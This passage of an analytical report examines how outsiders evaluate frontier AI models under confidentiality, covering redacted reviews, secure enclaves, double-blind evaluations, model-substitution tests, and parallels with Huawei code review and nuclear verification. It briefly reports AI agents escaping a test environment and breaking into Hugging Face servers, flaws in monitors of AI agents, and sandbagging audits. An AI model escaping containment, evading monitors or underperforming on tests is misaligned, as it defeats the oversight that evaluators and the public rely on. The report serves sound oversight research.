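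The companies can negotiate over which facts to release, while METR keeps control of the conclusions. The report begins with a redaction summary statement that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR also published a list of the procedure's weaknesses. A company could leave the project silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose an evaluator assesses 100 companies and finds a serious problem at 20 of them. If ten of those 20 leave after reading their private reports, but only four of the other 80 do, the public report covers 86 companies, ten of which have a serious problem. Readers would conclude that about 12% of companies have one, when the true share is 20%, even if everything in the report about the remaining companies were accurate.

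If the evaluator could name the 14 companies that left, readers could work out that about 71% of them had a serious problem. A company with a bad result therefore benefits from being able to leave silently. The option to leave also gives a company some influence over the evaluator while it is still taking part, because an evaluator that has spent weeks on the work has a reason to keep every company in the study. Readers of the *Frontier Risk Report* know which four companies stayed, but under these terms a fifth could have joined and left without readers knowing.

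METR let companies drop out silently partly to keep good working relationships with them, and some might have refused to take part otherwise. A less damaging compromise is to announce the participants at the start. Anthropic accepted something similar when METR reviewed its reports in spring 2026. Anthropic could veto the reviews, but METR could tell the public throughout that it was working on them, so people would have noticed if one never appeared.

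The redaction statement also leaves out some redactions. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark where. METR says it had a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions.

Companies could also ask METR to anonymize their information. If a report on four companies attributes a failure to "one participant", customers cannot tell which company to avoid, and the three companies that did not fail also come under suspicion. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

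METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Careful authors drop weak claims, and METR stands by its conclusions, but it doesn't mention doing the same with flattering claims. If an evaluator drops weak criticism and keeps equally weak praise, the company will look better than the evidence justifies.

### Telling different readers different amounts

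Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a summary of a 2025 METR note, describes tiered disclosure, in which a developer shares sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. A drawback, according to the note, is that disclosure could give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks.

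Suppose an evaluator discovers a phrase that switches off a model's filter against biological weapons. Each audience needs something different.

| Reader | What the evaluator could report |
|---|---|
| The developer | The exact phrase and the transcripts, immediately |
| The government | How serious the weakness is, whether other companies' models share it and how quickly the developer responds |
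| Other evaluators, under a confidentiality agreement | The type of attack, so that they can test other models |
| The public | Which model versions had the weakness, how long it took to find and whether it still worked after the developer's fix |

The public version leaves out the phrase but keeps what a customer or legislator needs to judge the developer. It should also name the bodies that received the confidential version, so that people can ask the government what it did with the information.

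UK AISI keeps the details of its test methods confidential so that developers cannot tailor their models to the tests. It publishes only some of its results and leaves out proprietary and security-sensitive information. In May 2024 it reported that five models were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get past their safeguards, but it called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and did not name their developers. It has since named models in many of its reports, including a November 2024 report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published jointly with the American institute that later became CAISI.

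CAISI published a detailed and unflattering evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. DeepSeek releases its weights, so CAISI could test the models without the company's cooperation. A government evaluator can therefore write most freely about models it obtained without an agreement, but it learns the most about closed models under agreements that limit what it can publish.

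Researchers who find an ordinary security flaw usually tell the maker first, give it time to fix the flaw and then publish. CAISI did this in 2025 after testing OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and finding two flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This approach works less well when the weakness lies in the model itself, because the developer may need months to train it away and cannot recall an open-weight model. The evaluator and developer can still agree on a date for publishing an outline of the finding, whether or not the developer has a fix by then.

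AI models may also learn from what evaluators publish. In 2026 METR announced that testers had found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. A full description of such a vulnerability could end up in the training data of the next model that those systems monitor. METR ends some of its reviews with a "canary", a unique string of characters that lets developers find a document and exclude it from training data, but this works only if developers search for the string.

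### What the law lets developers remove

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact information from the safety documents it must publish if the redaction is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

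These duties roughly match METR's tests of scope and justification. But SB 53 does not require an outsider to check the reasons, weigh the public's interest or say whether the missing text would change a reader's conclusion. A false reason might violate the Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though someone would first have to discover it was false. The five-year rule helps because investigators can later compare the two versions, and a developer that expects this has more reason to label its cuts honestly.

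The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The public cannot obtain either through a records request. From 2027, the office is to publish a yearly report that combines and anonymizes the incident information. Few companies build frontier models, so the office may have to keep its descriptions vague to stop readers from guessing which company was involved.

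The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 let developers redact their published safety protocols to protect trade secrets, private information about employees and customers, and public safety. But if the attorney general or the state's homeland security division asked for the protocol, a developer could redact only what federal law required. The final version of the act is modelled on California's law.

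Under the original New York rule, a regulator with enough staff could have compared the full text with the public version and corrected anything misleading.

### Confidentiality agreements and publication review

Evaluators who want private information usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and developers often ask to read the evaluator's report before publication. For the 2025 pilot, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look for leaks but not try to approve METR's conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR said the missing information was not important to any of its major conclusions.

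Anthropic could also veto the March review. It still had that right in October, when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed its August risk report, though Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. METR says Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from its two November publications, for which METR had deeper access. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed.

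A developer's power to veto publication can weaken a reassuring review by making evaluators reluctant to write alarming ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model poses a high risk, and evaluators write reassuring reviews for 95% of low-risk models and 20% of high-risk ones. A reassuring review then lowers the reader's estimate to about 2.3%. If the developer blocks only alarming reviews and evaluators don't change what they write, this figure stays the same, because every reassuring review still appears. But if the veto leads evaluators to write reassuring reviews for half of the high-risk models, the estimate falls only to about 5.5%.

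A veto can therefore do harm even if a developer never uses it, and the absence of redactions does not show that the evaluator wrote freely. Readers also lose any alarming reviews that the developer does block, and they can notice this only if they knew a review was coming.

Publishing successive versions of a review shows readers what changed during negotiations. METR reviewed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, then reviewed it again after Anthropic revised it in response to METR's comments. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the first, because it covered the report as METR first received it. The second review contained two fewer significant criticisms and six fewer minor ones. If METR had published only the second, Anthropic's original reasoning would have looked stronger than it was.

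For the 2025 pilot, readers got only the totals. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor, because Anthropic had fixed or answered many of them. But readers cannot see which arguments had to be fixed, so if a company repeats a mistake in its next report, they may think it is new.

An evaluator can easily list the kinds of material it left out. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato explained that the omitted material included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August 2025.

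Confidentiality also affects what evaluators say outside their reports. METR (2026) tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a certain part, but outside official communications they should avoid saying, for example, that no company has a model close to doing a certain task. METR also warns them against confirming that they do *not* have access to something, since people could work out by elimination what they do have access to. Staff who know of an alarming result should therefore sound the same as staff who don't, so readers should not take their silence as reassurance.

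### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators depend on what the developer's employees are willing to tell them, and those employees have confidentiality duties too. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

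OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not describe the violations in more detail.

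Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, that talking to METR was his job, and that he received no further details. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

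Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the messages that would show this are confidential. A company needs to be able to enforce its rules, because if any employee could send anything to an evaluator and call it safety work, developers would soon admit fewer evaluators. But the researchers also fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If the researchers are right, evaluators will get more guarded answers, and readers of the evaluators' reports will not be able to tell.

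A contract between the developer and the evaluator could reduce this danger by naming the employees who may talk to the evaluator, listing the subjects that need prior approval, and protecting anyone who answers in good faith within those limits. If the developer later dismissed one of these employees for a breach, it could ask a neutral person to read the disputed messages and publish a short finding. The public would otherwise have to choose between two accounts that it cannot check.

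### How to read a redacted report

A reader who cannot see the hidden evidence can still ask some questions about it:

1. Could the developer block the report or change its conclusions, and would anyone have known if it had?
2. Does the report show where the cuts are and what kind of information they contain?
3. Has someone outside the company read the missing text and confirmed the reasons for removing it?
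4. Do the stated reasons fit the subject? A wish to keep research methods from competitors is a good reason to cut a passage on training, but a poor one for hiding the number of safety incidents.
5. What would remain of the conclusion if the reader ignored everything hidden?

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models does fairly well on the first four. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, a reason that fits the assessment's subject. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

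Some conclusions depend on hidden evidence more than others. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also published an analysis of Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks, which gave a factor of 1.9, while other reasonable calculations gave between 1.1 and 2.9. A reader who ignored the hidden evidence would therefore reach much the same range, though still relying on Anthropic's own scores.

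The same reader would have much less reason to accept METR's conclusions about risk, because those depended most on the missing evidence. A regulator could reasonably use the speed-up estimate as it stands but ask to read the redacted evidence before relying on METR's view that the risk was low.

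## What do structured access and secure evaluation make possible?

METR could judge Anthropic's redactions because its staff had read the hidden text, but every outsider who reads a secret could leak it. With structured access, outsiders use or study a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy. Secure evaluation adds hardware or mathematics that lets each side check some of what the other did.

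### From structured access to a research interface

Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that an AI model is both information and a tool. A developer that shares the weights loses control of how people use the model. If it keeps the weights and runs the model as an online service, it can vet users, monitor their use and withdraw a function that proves dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of such a service.

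Shevlane argues that releasing only part of the information is a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't produce text or found substitute code online and could use the full model.

Shevlane wrote mainly about preventing misuse, but also suggested that academics could study how a private model works internally without having a copy of it. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* proposed special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial users get.

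Bucknall and Trager (*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2023) reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what researchers would need from structured access. Industry researchers wrote 37 of the papers and had access to study their own organisation's models for 26 of them. Academics wrote 18 and had such access for one. None of the 19 papers on alignment or the 25 on interpretability relied only on an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model.

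| Research | Functions it needs |
|---|---|
| Evaluation: measuring what a model can do | Repeated automated queries; related models to compare; sometimes fine-tuning; details of the training data to explain results |
| Alignment: making a model behave as intended | Several kinds of fine-tuning; related models; details of how the developer trained them |
| Robustness: resisting attacks and unusual inputs | Output probabilities; fine-tuning; gradients |
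| Interpretability: explaining how a model works inside | Reading and changing weights and activations |

Interpretability research needs the most sensitive access, though researchers may not have to see a model's parameters. An interface could let them switch off part of a model and watch how its behaviour changes, or train a probe on activations that never leave the developer's servers. One interviewee thought researchers could map what happens where in a model without seeing its parameters, but another expected any such method to reveal the number and sizes of the model's components.

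Some of the missing functions would be easy for developers to provide. One researcher published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed the model had been trained on human feedback, then learned from several credible sources that it had not. Bucknall and Trager therefore wanted a "research API" to identify exactly which model is answering and to keep old versions available. It would also offer output probabilities, fine-tuning and families of related models.

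Developers have since offered some of the access on this list. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* mentions higher usage limits, subsidised credits and custom fine-tuning for some evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure cloud lets customers fine-tune GPT-4o. Some evaluators have also received the raw chain of thought and model versions without safety training. Bucknall and Trager's list has no separate item for the chain of thought. This supports the warning in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) that such lists are provisional because new models may allow new kinds of access. Access to activations and gradients was still the main gap in early 2026.

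### Evaluators have secrets too

Most discussion of access concerns the developer's secrets, but *Ensuring mutual privacy* also considers the evaluator's. A mutual privacy problem exists when the developer and the evaluator each require some information that the other wants to hide.

Evaluators mainly want to hide their test questions, because a model that has trained on them can do well from memory. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests. If half of a test's requests have leaked into its training data together with proper refusals, and the model refuses all of those, the test will measure a rate of 2.5%. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also contain dangerous information. Some evaluators, such as UK AISI, keep their methods secret as well.

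Leaks of this kind seem to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in the training data of about half of 31 models.

An evaluator using an ordinary API sends the developer every question in readable form. Some developers offer not to store this data, but the evaluator may have no way to verify that they don't. This is one reason the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private one. Developers also have a legitimate interest in reading the queries to check that evaluators stay within agreed limits.

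A developer that cannot see a test also cannot help to improve it. After reading METR's audit of an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the method. *Ensuring mutual privacy* says the developer could instead give the evaluator more access and information. The evaluator could also ask general questions about how to get the best performance from the model without revealing the test.

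The two sides could give their secrets to a neutral intermediary, but they would have to find one they both trust, and the developer would lose some control. A secure enclave uses a computer chip to do much of the intermediary's job.

### A test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

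Trask, Messing and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the questions and the scoring code. They can exchange mock versions first, so that each can write compatible software without seeing the real files.
2. One of them rents the enclave and starts it. That party can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
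3. The chip signs a report containing a hash of each layer of software, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. This is called attestation. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. It also supplies a random number that the report must contain, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. Both parties send their code and secret files into the enclave through encrypted channels.
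5. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs it only if both approve.
6. The enclave sends the agreed result to one or both parties and shuts down.

The review in step 5 is awkward if the code is secret too. Trask and colleagues let a party black out some of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, which do things like add numbers and cannot send data anywhere. The other party doesn't learn what the hidden lines calculate, but knows that they cannot leak the questions or the weights.

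The protection fails if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together to break it, or if somebody extracts the chip's secrets. Researchers have found ways to attack earlier enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from side effects of a chip's activity.

### Trials in 2024 and 2026

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, software that coordinates the submission and approval of code. OpenMined first tried tools of this kind on social media. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), it worked with Dailymotion, Twitter and LinkedIn in 2023 to let outside researchers study the platforms without exposing private data.

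*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small 2024 trial in which staff from UK AISI and Anthropic joined OpenMined to use an enclave. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's secret questions. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. The evaluator could still see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

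In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the first trials with real secrets in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. AVERI tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts.

| Trial | Model | Test | Time and cost | Outcome |
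|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2; at most 1.5 billion parameters | Five rows of public biology data | 28 minutes; money cost not reported | Worked, with the architecture visible |
| AVERI and Google DeepMind, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite; size not disclosed | Prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime that no model had processed before | Not reported | Test completed; no scores in the technical report |
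| Singapore AISI and Google DeepMind, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite; size not disclosed | Private prompts about harmful content in Singapore | Not reported | Test completed; no scores in the technical report |

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI's evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. AVERI's staff graded the replies themselves. Hiding the prompts and replies protects the questions, but it also stops Google DeepMind from checking the grades. If AVERI reported a dangerous answer and Google disputed it, AVERI would have to reveal the prompt or show it to somebody both sides trusted.

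AVERI still had to trust Google more than the method is meant to require. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict all of it. Outsiders also could not check the fingerprint of one software layer, because they could not rebuild that layer exactly. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and Google owned both the model and the cloud. The trial therefore protected better against an accidental leak, such as prompts ending up in a log that later feeds training, than against a determined attempt by Google to read the prompts.

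Larger models will be harder to test this way. The AVERI trial used a single Nvidia H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes and would need at least 25 such processors. The timing of messages between processors could leak information about the model, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues call for research on this.

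The computing slowdown is a smaller obstacle, since enclaves slow the processors by less than 5%. In the 2026 trials, as in the 2024 one, the bottleneck was negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. Thoroughly checking the enclave's software takes even longer. NCC Group (2025), a security company, needed 100 person-days to review Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud service built on similar technology, and that review excluded the underlying confidential computing platform. An evaluator with a one-week window could not repeat such work, but one review of a standard system could serve many evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that will inform voluntary standards.

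### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights and then prove that a certain reply came from those weights without revealing them. The evaluator would not have to trust a chip manufacturer.

The drawback is that such proofs require a lot of computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving 10,000 replies one after another would take about 104 days, and frontier models are far larger. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still considered such tools too inefficient for large computations. The two auditing designs discussed in *Ensuring mutual privacy* also let the developer see the whole audit, so they do not keep the evaluator's questions secret.

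### Is the tested model the one that customers get?

A developer could give evaluators a cautious version of a model and sell a more helpful one. *Ensuring mutual privacy* warns that developers have an incentive to do this, because the changes that make a model sell better may make it do worse in a safety test. The two versions can also differ for innocent reasons, such as the developer fixing a bug or storing the weights less precisely to save money.

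As a simple precaution, the developer can give every version an identifier, which can be an arbitrary number that reveals nothing about the model. The evaluator must still trust the developer to attach the identifier to the right model.

Evaluators can check whether a model has been substituted by sending the same prompts before and after release and comparing the replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this that typically detected an altered model about 77% of the time, using around ten replies per prompt. The paper applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models, and 11 gave replies that did not match the weights Meta had published. A closed model has no published weights to compare with, so evaluators must use replies saved from the original test.

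Small changes take many queries to detect. Suppose the tested model answers 80% of questions correctly and the released one 75%. An evaluator who compares only the scores, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, needs about 1,100 independent questions per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the released model scores 79%, the evaluator needs about 26,000. A difference that appears only after a rare trigger can go undetected even with as many queries as is feasible.

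The evaluator should send the later queries from ordinary customer accounts, since a developer that recognises an evaluator's account could keep serving it the tested model. The evaluator should also find out what caused a mismatch before blaming anyone, because a new system prompt or filter can change the replies while the weights stay the same.

Attestation can provide stronger evidence if the public service also runs in an enclave. Microsoft already offers something similar on Azure. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's service publishes a policy stating which versions of the model, the software and the system prompt are approved, and anyone can verify it. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues applied this approach to safety testing by running standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 inside an enclave.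 They designed the system so that users can later verify that the model they are using passed the audit.

The fingerprint must cover the weights for this to work. In the Gemini trial, the weights entered the enclave after the software had started, so a fingerprint of the software alone would not identify them. The approved code would also have to compute and report a fingerprint of the weights. Even then, changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, so an evaluator cannot use it to distinguish a harmless update from a dangerous one. The evaluator could use it to learn that the model has changed, then run new tests to find out how much.

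### What a proven test leaves out

Attestation can show that an enclave ran the agreed test on the files it received, but not that the test was a good one. If the questions cover only well-known viruses, even a perfectly secure evaluation will provide no information about obscure ones. An enclave could also search a developer's training data for dangerous material without revealing the rest, but it could not detect whether the developer had left some files out.

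Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that an enclave might also halt a model that tampered with its own test environment, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But the chip fingerprints each layer of software when it loads, so it could miss a later change in memory.

This method is poorly suited to exploratory work. An evaluator who gets a strange reply wants to follow it up immediately, often with an unplanned test. If every new program needed the 27 minutes of agreement that the 2024 trial required, agreeing on 50 follow-ups would take both organisations more than 22 hours. The auditors in the sandbagging game by Taylor and colleagues kept switching between methods and could hardly have submitted all their code in advance. The two sides could approve a general program that lets the evaluator type any prompt or run any analysis from a fixed menu. This would speed up the work,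 but the developer would know less about what the evaluator was doing with its model.

### Working on the developer's premises

A simpler option is for the evaluator to work at the developer's office, on the developer's machines. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) called this "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". It became more feasible in 2026, when some developers began giving evaluators employee-like access.

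For security, Charnock and colleagues list escorts, background checks, supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file a visitor opens. Companies in other industries already use these measures, none of which requires a new kind of chip.

| | API | Secure enclave | On site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer read the test questions? | Yes | No, if the software and hardware are sound | Usually |
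| Can the evaluator change the test midway? | Yes, within the limits of the interface | Only within the approved code | Yes |
| Can the evaluator study activations and weights? | Only if the interface allows it | In principle, but the trials did not try it | Yes, with permission |
| What shows which model answered? | The developer's word | A signed fingerprint, if it covers the weights | The developer's word and any records the evaluator may inspect |
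| Can the evaluator read documents and question staff? | Not through the interface | Not through the enclave | Yes, with permission |

Working on site is usually better for an evaluator who doesn't yet know what to look for. The enclave is better for repeating a fixed test whose questions must stay secret, especially when the evaluator doesn't trust the developer not to read them. An evaluator could explore a model on site, write new private questions based on what it learns, and run them in an enclave each time the developer updates the model. The developer's staff would know roughly what the evaluator had been looking for, but they would not have seen the questions.

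## What happened in other fields when inspectors could not see everything?

An evaluator working on a developer's premises may see nearly everything, while one using a secure enclave may see only a score. Inspectors of network equipment and nuclear weapons have tried versions of both arrangements. People badly misjudged incomplete evidence when they were too suspicious in the search for Iraq's weapons and too trusting in the emissions tests of Volkswagen's cars.

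### Huawei's source code in Banbury

The Chinese company Huawei supplied much of the equipment in Britain's telephone and internet networks, and officials worried that this exposed the networks to spying or sabotage. In 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who searched the company's products for weaknesses.

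According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. They needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. Huawei had approved the building to hold all its source code. In 2018 the staff evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the network operators.

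Critics worried most about independence. A reply from the UK Government (2013) quotes a parliamentary committee that called the centre a "self-policing arrangement" and doubted that it could provide enough assurance. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) nevertheless recommended keeping the staff on Huawei's payroll, because outsiders would have had less access. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder to show their code to anyone else. The review instead proposed an oversight board chaired by a senior official from the intelligence agency GCHQ, with Huawei as deputy chair. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and it found no major concerns.

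The more serious problem was whether the staff were reading the right code. Operators install a binary, the machine-readable program that a computer builds from source code. Unless reviewers can build the same binary from the code they have read, the networks may be running something else.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* advised that the centre had done its part to ensure that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. It later emerged that Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the source code. The board reported in 2018 that when Huawei delivered the code again in 2017, every new package contained more code than before. Huawei's process for building binaries was also not repeatable. In a pilot with four products, engineers could rebuild only one after much effort, and a year later no British operator had been able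 to install that version. The board now offered only "limited assurance".

By the HCSEC Oversight Board's next report (2020), the centre had matched the code to the binary for eight builds, but only as a "bespoke project" and not as a routine result of Huawei's engineering. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded further progress on matching but no overall improvement in software quality. A contractual matter had also limited the government's choice of products for the centre to examine.

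The board's confidence therefore fell as its reviewers learned more. Officials thought the defects came from poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. Huawei (2019) responded that the 2019 report confirmed its technology had no backdoors. The board had not said so, and could hardly have, because it didn't know whether the code its reviewers had read was the code in use. Nobody has publicly shown that the equipment in Britain contained a deliberate backdoor, but the centre could not rule one out.

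The board included a Huawei executive, but its members unanimously agreed on the critical 2019 report and decided that it needed no confidential annex. Readers of AI evaluations rarely get a complete analysis that the company being evaluated has endorsed.

American sanctions then undermined the arrangement. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, said in July 2020 that the sanctions could stop Huawei from sending equipment and designs to its own evaluation centre. Huawei would also have to redesign its products with new components and tools, and the NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in the redesigned products. The government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. American pressure probably played a part, but the official argument did not depend on finding a backdoor in the new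 equipment.

An AI evaluator has one advantage over the staff in Banbury, because a fingerprint of a model's weights can show whether two copies are identical. The evaluator still has to check the filters, the system prompt and the software around the model. Reading weights is also less useful than reading source code, because an expert can recognise a security flaw in code but nobody can read weights in the same way. The British government could also keep Huawei's products out of its networks, while no private evaluator has that power over a developer.

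### Nuclear weapons behind an information barrier

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative to find ways for IAEA inspectors to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons programmes. The inspectors' normal instruments would have revealed secrets about weapon design. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a measuring device that solves this problem by showing the inspector only "yes" or "no".

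The host country places a sealed container inside a shielded chamber, where detectors record its gamma rays and neutrons. Computers behind the shielding then check whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons material, and whether the mass exceeds an agreed threshold. If the threshold were two kilograms, containers with 2.1 and four kilograms would produce the same result. The computers have no hard drives and store secret data only in memory that needs power. If anyone opens the device during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cuts the power, which erases the data.

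The host fears that this device will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to return "yes" for everything. Inspectors usually test an instrument on a sample whose contents they know, but here the contents of every realistic sample are secret.

Langner and colleagues therefore gave the device two modes. In open mode, inspectors can measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. In secure mode, they see only the answers. The designers kept the security circuits separate from the measuring equipment so that the equipment would not register which mode it was in and would behave the same in both. AI evaluators would like a similar guarantee that models able to tell a test from real use will behave the same in both.

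Even without any cheating, two American prototypes developed intermittent faults in secure mode that did not occur in open mode. The engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because secure mode hid the diagnostic information they needed. They suggested giving the host private error codes and letting inspectors feed artificial signals into the device to test it without the host's samples.

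Random choice can also help. Suppose the host supplies ten devices and has rigged five. Inspectors who pick three at random and take them apart have about a 92% chance of finding at least one rigged device, if they can recognise tampering. They can then use one of the remaining seven for the measurement.

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, before the IAEA had used such a device to verify real weapons material. Scientists continued the technical work, and Britain and Norway later developed information barriers together. The UK Government (2010) describes this as the first time a nuclear and a non-nuclear state had tried to work together in this field. Since no country has relied on these devices to enforce a treaty, nobody knows how often a determined host could fool them.

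Even a perfect device would leave some doubt. Three correct answers show that a container holds enough plutonium of the right kind, but not that it holds a warhead. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, describes an alternative in which the device compares each item with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead. Inspectors must then trust that the warhead used to make the template was real. Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that inspectors may be able to spot a fake with fairly high certainty but cannot prove that a weapon is genuine without opening it, so any agreement has to tolerate some uncertainty.

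Secure enclaves give AI evaluators something similar to an information barrier. The list of attributes to measure is harder to copy, because AI researchers have no set of measurements that identifies a dangerous model the way physicists' measurements identify weapons-grade plutonium.

A newer proposal, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), may transfer better to AI. It would give each warhead a "passport" of cryptographic commitments. A country commits to each record when it makes it, which fixes the contents while keeping them secret, and may later have to prove what the record said. An AI developer could publish a commitment to its training logs every week, and an evaluator could later ask to read the logs from randomly chosen weeks. The developer could not rewrite old logs without detection, though it could have recorded false ones from the beginning.

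### Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons

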